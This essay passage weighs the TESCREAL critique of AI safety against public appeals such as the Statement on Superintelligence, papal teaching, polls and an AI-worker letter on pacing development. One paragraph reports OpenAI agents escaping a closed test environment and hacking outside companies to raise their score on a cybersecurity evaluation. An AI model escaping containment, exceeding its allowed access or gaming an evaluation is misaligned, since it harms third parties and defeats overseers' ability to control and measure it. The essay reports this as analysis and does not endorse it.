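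Gebru and Torres call this the first wave. In the second, which began with the genetic engineering of the 1970s, enthusiasts hoped to alter people directly instead of waiting for generations of selective breeding. Julian Huxley connects the old eugenics to transhumanism. In 1957 he wrote that humanity could transcend itself by controlling the mechanisms of heredity, and he was president of the British Eugenics Society from 1959 to 1962. In Torres's account, eugenicists who had hoped to perfect the human stock went on to seek a superior posthuman species. Modern transhumanists usually want to leave enhancement to individual choice, a position known as liberal eugenics. Torres thinks this would restrict freedom in practice.

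Gebru and Torres also claim that the old prejudices survived. In 1996, leading figures on the extropian mailing list ranked races by intelligence, while other members worried that the press would call the movement neo-eugenic or neo-Nazi. Torres told Truthdig's audience that several leading longtermists had approvingly cited the work of Charles Murray, co-author of *The Bell Curve*, a bitterly disputed book about IQ. The paper also quotes Cremer, who described an internal effective altruist metric that would subtract points from a candidate with an IQ of 100 and add points only for an IQ above 120.

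These are good reasons to examine how the movement chooses its members and whose interests it overlooks, but they do not yet bear on whether AI is dangerous.

### When origins count as evidence

The genetic fallacy is rejecting a claim merely because of where it came from. The German chemist August Kekulé said that the ring structure of benzene came to him in a daydream about a snake seizing its own tail. A daydream is poor evidence, but other chemists tested the idea. Likewise, a warning that a machine might escape human control could be correct even if a eugenicist had been the first to give it.

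Origins do sometimes matter, though. If the only reason to believe something is that a certain person said it, that person's interests and record matter. Origins also matter when someone would have held the belief whether or not it was true. A man who reads the time from a stopped clock may happen to be right, but his belief gives nobody else a reason to agree. A concept can also keep assumptions from the setting where people first used it, and later users may adopt them without noticing.

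Gebru and Torres's best historical argument is about inherited assumptions. First-wave eugenicists ranked people on a scale of intelligence. If AI researchers picture progress as a climb up the same scale, past the average person and then the genius, they may have inherited a mistake about what intelligence is. Anyone who argues that AI will become dangerous by rising along that scale has to defend the idea that intelligence can be ranked this way.

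Much of the case for concern about AI doesn't depend on the idea that a single number can measure intelligence. A system that can break into power stations and deceive its supervisors is dangerous even if that idea is wrong. OpenAI's definition of AGI refers to economically valuable work and doesn't mention IQ.

Reliance on testimony is also a problem. No one can measure the chance that AI will kill everyone, so legislators depend partly on the judgement of people who study the question. If most of those people came through the same movement, a legislator should look for opinions from outside it, but should not conclude that the risk is zero.

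### Warnings from outside the movement

One way to test whether concerns about AI safety depend on a particular ideology is to look for people who reached them without it. Norbert Wiener, the American mathematician who founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines, published a warning about machines in 1960. Tech Policy Press' *Contesting AI Safety* quotes his fear that "the dominance of the machine" came closer as machines became more efficient and worked at a higher psychological level, which he considered a catastrophe. He thought machines could transcend some of their designers' limitations. He also wrote that people who cannot intervene once a machine is running had better be sure that its purpose is the one they really want.

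Wiener's argument concerns a designer who asks a machine for the wrong thing and can't stop it in time. He was writing 28 years before the Extropy Institute opened, and his argument doesn't involve posthumans or trillions of future lives. The alignment community tries to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend. In *Views on AI aren't binary*, Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2024) also trace this community to problems in mid-century control theory. They add that today it consists largely of people motivated by reducing existential risk.

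Bill Joy is a less clear example because he drew on forecasts from inside the bundle. Joy, a co-founder of Sun Microsystems, warned in *Wired* in April 2000 that robotics, genetic engineering and nanotechnology threatened humanity's survival. A conversation with Ray Kurzweil, the best-known singularitarian, had helped persuade him to take the forecasts seriously and left him more worried. But Joy did not want the future Kurzweil hoped for. He proposed that humanity give up some kinds of research altogether, which is nearly the opposite of the boundless expansion the extropians wanted.

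Bristow and colleagues report that some critics think all of the alignment community's concerns are fundamentally rooted in eugenics. Wiener's warning is a counterexample to that claim, but it does not show that AI safety would have grown into a large field without effective altruists and their money. Gebru and Torres could also accept everything he wrote and still blame transhumanists for the AGI race.

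The philosopher Seth Lazar makes a similar complaint about the history as a whole, calling the TESCREAL account "highly polemical" and saying that it ignores many other strands in the history of AI. Torres replied that being polemical is "in the eye of the beholder", which answers the complaint about tone but not the one about omissions.

### Paradise and apocalypse

Gebru and Torres also compare the bundle to a religion. They argue that its adherents tell two stories about AGI, one in which it brings paradise and another in which it brings doom. David Pearce, who founded the World Transhumanist Association with Bostrom, wrote of abolishing suffering and spreading "paradise engineering throughout the universe", and Kurzweil expected an end to illness. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom called doom the default outcome of a misaligned AGI, but he still thought people should build an aligned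 one.

The two stories can support the same project. *TESCREAL*, an encyclopedia entry by Torres, describes the reasoning that utopia is probably impossible without AGI, so humanity must build AGI as quickly as possible while making sure that its builders can control it. On this reasoning, the danger becomes a reason to trust the right builders with the work rather than to stop.

Brennan sees nothing sinister in the resemblance to religion. Atheists have looked for purpose in improving this world since at least the *Humanist Manifesto* of 1933, and most political movements promise something better and warn of something worse. A doctor who says that an infection will kill her patient but an antibiotic will cure it also tells a story of doom and rescue, and whether to believe her depends on the medical facts.

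The argument that AGI is dangerous and so a particular company should be trusted to build it deserves more suspicion. It depends on the further premises that somebody will build AGI whatever governments do, and that this company would build it more safely than its rivals. Neither premise is a religious belief, and the company has an obvious interest in both. A regulator can doubt them while accepting everything the company says about the danger.

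### The same people and the same money

The overlap in people and money is the best documented part of the paper. Peter Thiel gave more than $1.6 million to the Singularity Institute, which Eliezer Yudkowsky founded and later renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. DeepMind's founders approached Thiel at his mansion after the institute's 2010 Singularity Summit, and he invested in their company. Elon Musk, Thiel, Sam Altman and others pledged $1 billion to OpenAI in 2015, and the effective altruist funder Open Philanthropy later granted it $30 million. Anthropic raised $704 million within a year of its founding, $500 million of it from Sam Bankman-Fried's companies.

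People who feared AGI helped fund the companies that are now building it. Musk signed the Future of Life Institute's March 2023 letter calling for a pause on large AI experiments, and founded the AI company xAI three months later. Ideology may explain this, but so may the ordinary wish to own a share of an important technology, and funding records are not enough to establish which explanation is right.

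Some of the links are also thin. Globaia lists a $5.16 million grant from Open Philanthropy under xAI, but the recipient was the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit whose executive director advises xAI. That role connects the two organisations, but it is little evidence of why Musk founded xAI.

Ahmed and colleagues, in *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, offer a more careful description of the network. They treat AI safety as an epistemic community, meaning a group whose members share ideas about what matters and how one can come to know it. They trace the origins of three core ideas, which are effective altruism, existential risk and AI safety, and describe how these brought several communities under one umbrella. Then they examine four ways in which the community develops its ideas and passes them on:

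- online community-building, through career advice and web forums
- AI forecasting
- research papers
- prize competitions

A student could discover AI safety on a forum, choose a career on the advice of an effective altruist organisation, enter a prize competition for essays on AI risk, and write a paper citing forecasts by people she met along the way, all without leaving the community. Each step is innocent, and cardiology students go through something similar. But cardiologists regularly find out whether their patients survive, whereas nobody can yet check a forecast of extinction. If ten researchers learned their estimate from the same forum, their agreement is much weaker evidence than agreement among ten who reached it independently.

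Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* suggests that researchers who built their own intellectual ecosystem left behind academia's problems but may also have lost some of its strengths. This worry about quality is sensible, and it gives outsiders a reason to demand that the community publish its arguments in a form others can challenge and pay critics to challenge them.

The three core ideas that Ahmed and colleagues trace make a smaller bundle than TESCREAL. Effective altruism is on both lists, and the concept of existential risk has roots in Bostrom's transhumanism, but extropianism and cosmism are not among the three. One can accept that a close-knit community shaped AI safety without accepting that its members want to re-engineer the universe.

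### Shared assumptions and shared creeds

The boldest claim is that people across the bundle believe the same things, even those who appear to be enemies. Accelerationists want to develop AI as fast as possible, while "doomers" expect it to kill everyone. Torres's *The Acronym Behind Our Wildest AI Dreams and Nightmares* traces both sides to TESCREAL. Torres told Truthdig's readers that the two sides share a vision of the future and differ mainly in how likely they think AGI is to kill everyone. *The TESCREAL Bundle*, DAIR's page about the paper, quotes Torres's judgement that accelerationists and effective altruists imagine "more or less identical" futures.

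Brennan, writing in *Asterisk*, a magazine with ties to effective altruism, accepts part of this. Yudkowsky thinks we should pause AI research indefinitely, while the investor Marc Andreessen thinks that people who delay AI have blood on their hands. Yet both assume that human minds are not unique, that the future will soon become very strange, that AI is among the technologies that matter most, and that our descendants can and should spread across the stars. Brennan compares them to Republicans and Democrats, who seem to agree on nothing, though a medieval peasant learning about American politics would notice that both parties want elections and equal laws. Similarly, an outsider may need to know about transhumanism to follow Andreessen's or Yudkowsky's arguments.

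Brennan argues that Torres mistakes the common assumptions of a conversation for a creed that everyone in it accepts. An effective altruist may worry about advanced AI without wanting to become posthuman or settle other planets. The distinction is fair, but at least one of the assumptions Brennan grants, that our descendants should spread across the stars, is a contested value and so belongs to a doctrine in Rawls's sense.

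If Torres is right that the two schools differ mainly over how likely AI is to kill everyone, their shared doctrine cannot by itself determine what policy to adopt. Yudkowsky and Andreessen both hold that doctrine but reach opposite conclusions because they disagree about that likelihood.

Torres's position suggests that the factual premise can lead people to a restrictive policy even if they don't hold the doctrine. Torres rejects longtermism and transhumanism but supports a policy close to Yudkowsky's. According to Brennan, Torres favors a moratorium on AI research, perhaps a permanent one, and has written that a global catastrophe is almost certain if advanced technologies keep developing at the current rate.

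Some versions of the argument do depend on the doctrine, as Gebru's own experience shows. More than ten years before the Truthdig discussion, someone told her that even a minuscule chance of a superintelligence exterminating humanity made AI the most important problem, because so many people could live in the future. She found this ridiculous. With a chance that small, the argument does fail if it leaves out future people. Brennan replies that people who worry about AI generally expect it soon, and that no significant number of them has rearranged their lives around a one-in-a-billion chance. An argument based on a substantial chance of death within decades doesn't need to count future people. It therefore matters how large a probability someone warning about AI has in mind.

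On the blog of the think tank IEET, James Hughes, a sociologist and transhumanist, and Eli Sennesh called TESCREAL a left-wing conspiracy theory that lumps together philosophies with mutually exclusive tenets. The complaint about incompatible tenets has some force. Extropians trusted free markets and spontaneous order over governments, and treated pessimism as a self-fulfilling prophecy, while Yudkowsky supports an international treaty that would permit military strikes to stop AI development. These views would be hard to hold together. But the label "conspiracy theory" seems unfair, because Gebru and Torres rely on published manifestos and reported investments, and their account doesn't depend on a secret plan.

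Oliver Habryka, who works on LessWrong, joked about being grouped with cosmists: "I've never in my life met a cosmist; apparently I'm great friends with them." But Gebru and Torres apply "TESCREAList" to people who, in their judgement, appear to endorse any or all of the ideologies, so the term can apply to Habryka even if he has never met a cosmist.

That answer weakens the rest of the case. If endorsing one component is enough to make someone a TESCREAList, we cannot infer from the label that the person accepts any of the others. One of the seven components is the belief that superhuman AI is coming, so nearly everyone who fears such AI qualifies. The claim that "doomers" are TESCREALists would then follow from the definition.

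Brennan and Torres both argue mainly from examples and impressions, which cannot establish how many people hold the full set of beliefs. A survey could help only if the same people answered questions about every component. Suppose 90% of AI safety researchers accepted each of the seven components. The share who accepted all seven could be as high as 90%, if the same people rejected every component, or as low as 30%, if different people rejected each one.

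The choice of respondents would matter just as much. People who answer a LessWrong questionnaire are probably more attached to the movement than researchers who took jobs in AI safety because the work interested them. A fair survey would sample these groups separately and include people who work on AI safety but belong to neither LessWrong nor effective altruism. It should also ask respondents whether they would still favour their preferred policy if they counted only people now alive, because that bears more directly on the legitimacy of a law than any question about space.

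### Whose harm counts as a safety problem

*Whose Safety?* (2026), by Silva with Serena Oduro, extends the critique from the movement's beliefs to the rules that large AI developers write for themselves in published safety frameworks. These frameworks state which model capabilities would require the developer to add safeguards. Silva observes that most focus on the same three dangers: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; offensive cyber operations; and loss of control. Most set no threshold for harms such as systematically disadvantaging Black applicants for jobs or housing. NVIDIA's and Cohere's frameworks are exceptions, since both cover discrimination.

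Silva explains this omission by drawing on Gebru and Torres's history and the work of Sylvia Wynter, a Jamaican theorist. Wynter argued that Western thought treats one kind of person, the white bourgeois man, as representative of all human beings. On Silva's reading, developers classify events that would reach that man as catastrophes and harm to Black people as mere bias.

Silva tested whether research follows the same pattern by using language models to classify the titles and abstracts of 69,290 papers from ten leading conferences between 2020 and 2025. Safety papers rose from 34 (0.5% of the total) in 2020 to 1,282 (6.4%) in 2025, when they overtook papers on AI ethics. Of the 2,182 safety papers in the whole period, 11% mentioned harm to people or social groups, compared with 78% of ethics papers. Eight of the safety papers mentioned race, and none named Black or African-diaspora communities.

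The last two figures partly reflect the definitions used. Silva classed papers on social bias in language models as ethics unless they treated it mainly as a problem of highly capable systems, so a paper centred on racial harm was unlikely to count as safety. Silva acknowledges this problem and adds measures meant to avoid it, including one based on vocabulary. Across 254 papers that focused on race, only three abstracts described the racial harm in the language of safety. This suggests that researchers themselves keep the subjects apart, though the reason could be prejudice, habit, or the fact that conferences on fairness already existed.

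In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) examine the simplest definition of AI safety, which is any research that aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI systems. They argue that this definition is in tension with how safety researchers and organisations talk. It would make a study of biased hiring software safety research. Relabelling such work would remove most of the gap that Silva measures, but it would not supply the thresholds missing from company frameworks.

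The boundary between AI safety and AI ethics research can do damage. Researchers have found that some methods for removing toxic language from AI systems harm racialised users, especially speakers of African American English. These methods are safety measures, but the researchers published their findings as ethics, so a developer who reads only safety research could miss them and repeat the mistake.

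Silva's count also fits badly with the idea that an apocalyptic ideology dominates the field. Only 28 of the 2,182 safety papers address four topics closely tied to catastrophe (control, scheming and deception, dangerous capabilities, and biological risk). Most of the rest concern topics such as how models work internally, how attackers get round their safeguards, and how to train them to behave. Some of those researchers may privately be thinking about extinction, but their papers are still useful to a hospital or bank that only wants a reliable system.

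The frameworks' thresholds pass the removal test too. A person needs no view about posthumans to want a developer to act when its model can help someone make a biological weapon. Silva challenges the order of priorities, which is where Rawls, too, looked for signs of distortion. Equal treatment is among the most important political values. Where the law already forbids discrimination by AI systems and officials enforce it, a company may reasonably use its framework for dangers the law does not yet cover. Where either is missing, a framework that omits discrimination leaves citizens exposed to a harm that is already happening, and the remedy is to add a threshold for it while keeping the one for biological weapons.

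## The 2025 Statement on Superintelligence and who shares the concern

Norbert Wiener, writing in 1960, feared uncontrollable machines without being influenced by transhumanists or effective altruists, but he was only one person. Defenders of AI safety claim that people with very different worldviews share the concern today, and their best evidence is a public appeal called the Statement on Superintelligence.

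The Future of Life Institute (FLI), a nonprofit that works on extreme risks from technology, launched the appeal on 22 October 2025. O'Brien (2025) reported the launch for the Associated Press in *Prince Harry, Meghan Markle join with Steve Bannon and Steve Wozniak*, and the names in that title explain much of the attention the appeal received. Semafor's *New petition calls for ban on AI "superintelligence"* (2025) notes that Silicon Valley ignored a similar, earlier FLI letter, which asked in March 2023 for a six-month halt to AI training.

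### The demand

The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* calls, in a single sentence, for a prohibition on developing superintelligence that would last until scientists broadly agree that the work will be safe and controllable, and until there is "strong public buy-in". A paragraph of context above that sentence describes superintelligence as AI that is far better than any human at practically every mental task, and notes that many leading companies hope to build it in the coming decade. It then lists what people fear: the loss of their economic role, freedom, dignity or control over events, harm to national security, and "even potential human extinction".

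The statement does not depend on longtermism. All the harms it lists would fall on people alive at the time, and extinction is included in its narrow sense, as one danger among several. The second condition, public approval, even fits badly with strong longtermism. If nearly all value lay in the far future, the approval of today's public would matter only as a means to a good outcome. The signatories instead require it in its own right, as a matter of democratic consent.

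The Statement's wording is loose, however. The web version of FLI's press release, dated five months after the launch (Hardin, 2026), defines superintelligence as AI that can outperform all humans at "most" cognitive tasks, while the Statement uses "essentially all". A system that beat everyone at two-thirds of cognitive tasks would meet only the press release's definition. Neither text specifies which scientists have to agree or how large a majority counts as strong buy-in. Gebru and Torres objected that nobody can test an undefined system for safety, and officials would have similar trouble enforcing a ban on one.

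Loose wording also lets people sign who would disagree about any precise version. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who signed, said in the press release that "this is not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense" and described it as a requirement for adequate safety measures. In the same release, FLI's president, Max Tegmark, said that experts want to ban superintelligence. A strict safety requirement could have the same effect as a ban for some years, but a legislature would have to write them as different laws.

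### The signatories and their reasons

The Statement had more than 15,000 signatures by the evening of its launch, according to the Future of Life Institute's newsletter. The count on its website later reached 71,390, including 5,000 from Ekō, a campaigning group that ran the same petition. The total is about nine people in every million worldwide, so it proves little, and the variety of the signatories matters more.

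| Outlook or role | Some signatories |
|---|---|
| Scientists | Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, who work on AI; the Nobel laureates John Mather and Frank Wilczek |
| Religious figures | Paolo Benanti, who advises the pope on AI; the evangelical leaders Johnnie Moore and Walter Kim |
| Populist right | Steve Bannon, Donald Trump's former aide; the talk radio host Glenn Beck |
| Left and centre-left | The actor Joseph Gordon-Levitt; Susan Rice, Barack Obama's national security adviser |
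| Former officials | Mary Robinson, once president of Ireland; Mike Mullen, a retired admiral who chaired the US Joint Chiefs of Staff |

The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #65* called the statement's signatories the broadest group ever to sign an open letter on AI safety. The centre organised an earlier letter about extinction, so it is hardly neutral, but its judgement looks right. Futurism's *Steves Unite* also described the mixture of right-wing media figures, left-leaning entertainers and military men.

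A signature shows only that someone accepted the statement. To learn whether longtermism motivated the signatories, we have to look at the reasons they gave. The press release quotes eleven signatories in addition to FLI's own president and executive director.

Bengio, who shared the Turing Award for work on neural networks, wants scientists to find out how to build systems "fundamentally incapable of harming people, whether through misalignment or malicious use". He also wants the public to have a stronger say. Russell is concerned because the developers themselves admit a significant chance of human extinction. Robinson, who served as the UN's human rights chief after her presidency, fears that the pursuit of superintelligence "threatens to undermine the very foundations of our common humanity". Jon Wolfsthal, who worked on nuclear policy at the US National Security Council, argues that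 nobody should release such a technology until its developers know it cannot escape human control.

Gordon-Levitt's complaint is different. He asks whether AI needs to groom children, "turn us all into slop junkies" and earn fortunes from advertising. These are objections to existing chatbots and social media companies, and they don't depend on whether anyone builds a superintelligence. His signature is evidence of anger at technology companies, which may be politically important, but it is weak evidence that he fears extinction.

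None of the eleven mentions people not yet born or hopes for a posthuman future. Only Russell and Mark Beall, a former Pentagon official, mention extinction. Several signatories object to AI replacing humanity, which a transhumanist might welcome. Prince Harry, for example, wants AI to "serve humanity, not replace it".

A press officer chose these quotations and could have left out any that mentioned trillions of future lives. The release also includes no reasons from Bannon or Beck, whose names make the list surprising. A defender cannot cite their signatures as proof that the populist right fears extinction, since the two men could as easily be worried about jobs or Silicon Valley's power. Still, Rawls's test applies to the arguments people offer in public, and a person with no interest in the far future could accept the arguments in the release.

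### The Catholic Church on AI

Catholicism is a useful case because it is a fully comprehensive doctrine that conflicts with transhumanism. If a Catholic argument supports caution about AI, that argument cannot depend on transhumanism.

Two Vatican departments issued *Antiqua et Nova*, a note on artificial intelligence, in January 2025 with Pope Francis's approval. The note raises the risk of extinction in its discussion of war. It condemns weapons that choose and strike targets without a human decision, then argues that machines that kill precisely are only a small step from machines capable of large-scale destruction. It reports that some AI researchers see an "existential risk" to "the survival of entire regions or even of humanity itself", and says this danger "demands serious attention".

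The phrase "existential risk" here refers to mass death, not to technological maturity or lost potential. It also covers threats to entire regions as well as human extinction, and Bostrom did not broaden the term in that way. The note's reason for concern is much older than the field of AI safety. The Church has long opposed weapons that put civilians at the mercy of an uncontrollable destructive power, and the note repeats the Second Vatican Council's call in the 1960s to evaluate war "with an entirely new attitude".

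According to the next paragraph, the theoretical risks deserve attention, but "the more immediate and pressing concern" is that people with bad intentions will misuse the technology. Critics who accuse AI safety of neglecting present harms could agree with much of this. Elsewhere the note discusses deepfakes, social scoring, and AI's water and energy use.

The note also sets limits on what governments may do about danger. It says that surveillance is unjustifiable when it aims to exploit people or restrict their freedom, and that those who conduct it must never exceed their authority. It asks institutions to follow subsidiarity, the Catholic principle that larger bodies should not take over what smaller ones can do properly. A Catholic who accepts the warning about extinction therefore has religious reasons to reject the constant universal surveillance that Bostrom considered.

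The note becomes openly theological when it discusses artificial general intelligence. It describes the optimism of "some circles of scientists and futurists" and warns that people who have lost touch with God may look to AI for meaning. It calls putting a human artefact in God's place idolatry, and adds that people who do so really worship themselves and become slaves to their own work. It quotes Francis's advice to look for solutions "not only in technology but in a change of humanity", by which he meant a moral change, not re-engineering the species. The note also judges a person's perfection by the depth of their charity and explicitly not by their knowledge, which is incompatible with Galton's ranking of minds.

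Pope Leo XIV, Francis's successor, devoted his first encyclical (a formal letter of papal teaching) to AI. *Magnifica Humanitas*, published in May 2026, opposes transhumanism, with some qualifications, denies that present AI systems are persons, and opposes leaving lethal decisions in war to machines. It mainly criticizes developing technology for power and efficiency at the expense of human dignity. Winfield reports in *Contradicting Trump, Pope Leo says artificial intelligence safety concerns not 'fake news'* that Leo used the encyclical to call for robust regulation and a slowdown.

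Yet the encyclical does not discuss AGI or superintelligence. Levin, in *Pope Leo's First AI Encyclical*, found the omission notable because the Vatican had raised both AGI and catastrophic risk only sixteen months earlier. Transformer's *What the Pope got wrong* described the language as softer than the 2025 note's. Häggström, in *Pope Leo XIV is concerned about AI*, was willing to overlook what he considered a superficial treatment of paid work for the sake of an alliance against "big tech and reckless accelerationists", but he thought the lack of any discussion of misaligned superintelligence was a worse flaw.

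These readers' disappointment is good evidence that the Vatican was not repeating the AI safety community's message. But the encyclical supports slower development because of what AI may do to work, war and human dignity, so defenders cannot accurately cite it as papal support for the extinction argument.

Leo came closer to that argument in September 2026. Reporters on the papal plane asked him what countries should do about catastrophic risks from AI, which Trump had called a "hoax". Leo answered that such concerns were not "fake news" and that "we can't just sit back and pretend nothing is going to happen". He also said he was not in a panic and slept at night. Wysocki (2026), in *What Pope Leo has said about an 'A.I. pause'*, points out that Leo had been talking about a pause long before that month's public quarrel about it.

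On the plane, Leo based his concern on what "many of the experts, specialists in AI" had said. A pope has his own reasons to care whether a machine might kill large numbers of people, but no special knowledge of whether one will. The Church's values are therefore independent of the AI safety movement, but it relies at least partly on AI specialists for the facts. The same is true of most of the Statement's famous signatories, including an actor and a retired admiral, so their support will not persuade a critic who thinks the danger is imaginary.

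The Vatican also has direct contact with the industry. *In first encyclical, Pope Leo urges world to 'disarm' AI*, from the US Conference of Catholic Bishops (USCCB), describes the Minerva Dialogues, nearly a decade of meetings between church leaders and Silicon Valley executives. Christopher Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic, spoke at the encyclical's presentation. Yet superintelligence, the most dramatic part of the companies' picture of AI, is missing from the encyclical, which is odd if, as someone might suspect, the companies passed on that picture at these meetings.

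Catholic arguments must also pass the removal test. Without belief in God, the charge of idolatry gives a legislator no reason to ban anything, but the objection to machines that kill civilians still holds. A law that prohibited superintelligence because it was an idol would impose a doctrine on citizens, as would a law that prohibited it for the sake of trillions of posthumans.

### Two evangelical signatories

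Some evangelical Protestant leaders have reached a position on superintelligence similar to the Catholic Church's, despite disagreeing with it on matters such as papal authority. Johnnie Moore wants companies to quickly build tools that cure diseases and solve practical problems, but opposes "autonomous smarter-than-human machines that nobody knows how to control". He calls building such machines dangerous, immoral and "completely unnecessary". Walter Kim worries that a race without "clear and morally informed parameters" will spoil AI's potential to relieve suffering.

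Anyone can share Moore's first and third objections, because whether a machine is dangerous is a question of fact, and so, largely, is whether narrower tools could provide the same benefits. His second objection, "immoral", may mean only that it is wrong to endanger people, which nearly everyone accepts, or it may express a belief about the proper place of human beings in creation. Moore did not explain which he meant, and he could drop the word without weakening his public case.

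Benanti, Moore and Kim are all Christians, so their agreement is not evidence of what Muslims, Hindus or Buddhists think. It does show that a person can oppose superintelligence from within a faith that does not accept transhumanism.

### What Americans told FLI's pollsters

FLI released a national poll of Americans alongside the Statement. According to the press release, 5% of respondents supported the status quo of unregulated development, 73% supported robust regulation, and 64% thought nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree it is safe and controllable. The release names no polling firm or sample size. FLI was also campaigning for the answer it received, which is a reason to examine the questions closely.

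Several reports of the 64% figure changed its meaning. Futurism wrote that respondents did not want superintelligence until someone could prove it "safe or controllable". Proof is a much stricter standard than agreement among scientists, though "safe or controllable" is weaker than "safe and controllable". A post on the rationalist forum LessWrong, *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence*, printed the full Statement and then reported "64% agreement on this", although the result in FLI's release mentions neither a prohibition nor public buy-in. Nolan (2025) wrote in *Prince Harry, Richard Branson, Steve Bannon, and 'AI godfathers'* that the public generally agreed with the Statement. A respondent who wanted companies to wait voluntarily for scientific agreement would count towards the 64% but might still oppose a legal ban.

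Tegmark went further, saying that "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence". He appears to have subtracted the 5% who supported the status quo from 100%. But the remaining 95% must include everyone who was unsure and anyone who wanted light rules and fast progress. On the poll's more specific question, which is the better guide, more than a third of respondents did not take FLI's side.

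Even the 64% may partly reflect the question's wording. Most people would say that a new medicine or aircraft should wait until experts agree it is safe, and a question that includes this condition invites the same answer about AI. It also leaves out what people might give up by waiting. A pollster could test the effect by splitting the sample at random. Half would hear only FLI's question, and the other half would also hear, before answering it, that waiting might delay cures for some diseases or let a Chinese company build superintelligence first. The difference between their answers would show how much the wording matters. Schubert, Caviola and Faber found that public views on extinction depend heavily on framing, so the difference could be large.

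Polls are especially relevant here because public buy-in is one of the Statement's two conditions. If people mainly want scientists to agree first, as the 64% figure suggests, they may approve once scientists agree, and requiring public buy-in would then add little protection. It would add more if the public developed its own reasons to refuse, such as job losses.

### Doubts about the list

Critics can answer that the organiser, FLI, belongs to the movement they are criticising. FLI wrote the text, selected the quotations and published the poll. In February 2026 it began a multimillion-dollar campaign for AI regulation called "Protect What's Human". A month later it promoted "pro-human" principles that conservative, progressive and civil society groups had endorsed. This is skilled coalition-building, and a suspicious reader might think FLI is a longtermist organisation that has learned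 to use other people's vocabulary.

Even if that is true, FLI's motives do not undermine its case, just as the town councillor's motives did not undermine the shop workers' case when he borrowed it for his Sabbath law. Signing a sentence about scientific consensus and public consent does not commit Robinson to any view about the far future.

FLI's role matters more when someone offers the signatures as evidence that the danger is real. Signatories who first heard of superintelligence from FLI's invitation add no evidence beyond FLI's own opinion. Hinton, Bengio and Russell spent decades doing AI research and can judge the technical claims for themselves, so their signatures are stronger evidence than all the others on the list.

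Signing also commits people to little. A signatory promises no money or votes, and a celebrity may gain welcome publicity. A broadcaster whose audience admires Trump does take a small risk by opposing an industry that Trump has championed. But no signatory has to live with the consequences of a prohibition, because none exists.

In a September 2026 letter published by the New York State Assembly (2026), lawmakers who led the writing of three state laws on advanced AI urged AI companies to work together to slow down. They thought this was probably the only way to prevent a catastrophe. They warned that if researchers cannot stop their models from going rogue, "much of our digital infrastructure" and other essential systems are in danger. Rawls's duty applies directly to these lawmakers, and the reason they gave was the safety of systems their constituents use every day.

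Most of the people named in FLI's release are American, and nearly all the rest are British, Canadian or European. None comes from China, India, Africa or Latin America, and the poll covered only the United States. This hardly matters for an American law, since only Americans would have to obey it, but it matters a great deal for a worldwide prohibition. That would also bind people in poorer countries, whom the poll left out and who may have more to gain from new medicines and cheaper expertise.

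Finally, a petition records only agreement. We know that Bannon and Rice both signed, but we don't know how many of the people FLI approached refused, or why. Even a long list of supporters shows little about how many people oppose the statement.

### "Pacing the Frontier"

In July 2026, employees of AI companies published their own letter. SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026) reported 1,134 signatories at launch, all at companies that build the most advanced models, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta. Two days later, Le360's *More than 1,200 AI workers urge US government to "deliberately pace" development* (2026) reported 1,273. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, was among the signatories.

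The signatories wanted the US government to help build the tools for slowing AI down if that ever becomes necessary, according to Nolan (2026) in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*. The letter's central passage, which Zvi reproduces in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, asks for an international effort to make it possible to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems. The signatories fear that this could speed up progress until nobody understands or controls the results. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* stresses that the letter asks for neither a stop nor a pause, and that the signatories disagree with one another.

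The case for government help is that competition pressures each company and country not to slow down alone. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares this to a game theory puzzle in which two prisoners each do better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, but both end up worse off than if they had kept quiet. Two AI companies might both prefer a slower race, but whichever slowed first would lose customers to the other. Only an agreement that binds both, with some way to check compliance, would solve this problem. The argument doesn't rely on any contested doctrine, and an economist could make the same one about overfishing.

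A week before the letter appeared, OpenAI disclosed that its agents (AI systems that act on their own over many steps) had broken out of a closed test environment and hacked at least two outside companies to score higher on a cybersecurity evaluation. Speaking afterwards about the next few years, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the industry might have to pace development so that society had time to "harden around some of these new capability levels".

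But the letter is a much weaker reply to the ideology charge than the Statement is. Its signatories come from many firms, but they work in one industry, often in one city, and many belong to the professional networks that Gebru and Torres describe. A critic who believes that a single outlook dominates the AI companies will take agreement among more than a thousand of their employees as confirmation. The signatories also have an interest in the outcome, because a government that sets the pace of AI development for every company might protect today's leading companies from new rivals.

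The employees have the advantage of knowledge, because they see models before the public does and some of them watch those models fail. If they say that development may outrun their ability to control it, they are reporting on their own work, which neither Prince Harry nor the pope can do. Some of them may have taken a risk by signing. A copy of the list that akrolsmir (2026) saved as *Pacing the Frontier* on the day of the launch has 867 names and 267 anonymous entries, so nearly a quarter of those who signed preferred to keep their names from the public, and perhaps from their colleagues.

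Adding the two lists together would be a mistake, because an employee who wants the option of slowing down may still hope to build superintelligence a few years later, while some signatories of the Statement hope that nobody ever builds it.

### A shared demand without shared principles

The signatories of the Statement differ in this way too, so they do not form an overlapping consensus in Rawls's sense, which requires agreement on principles. If both conditions were met in 2040, with scientists broadly agreeing that they could build superintelligence safely and most of the public willing, the coalition would split. Bengio, who spoke in the press release of advancing "toward superintelligence" safely, would presumably let the work begin. Moore might not, since he called such machines immoral and unnecessary as well as dangerous. The actor Stephen Fry, another signatory, believes that a superintelligence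 is "by definition" something we could neither understand nor control, so in his view the first condition can never hold.

The Statement does not commit its signatories to a shared principle that they could apply to new disputes, so they cannot rely on each other when one arises. They have not agreed on how much risk a government may let companies impose on the public, or on what a government may do to people who break a prohibition. They would have to settle both questions before they could support the same bill.

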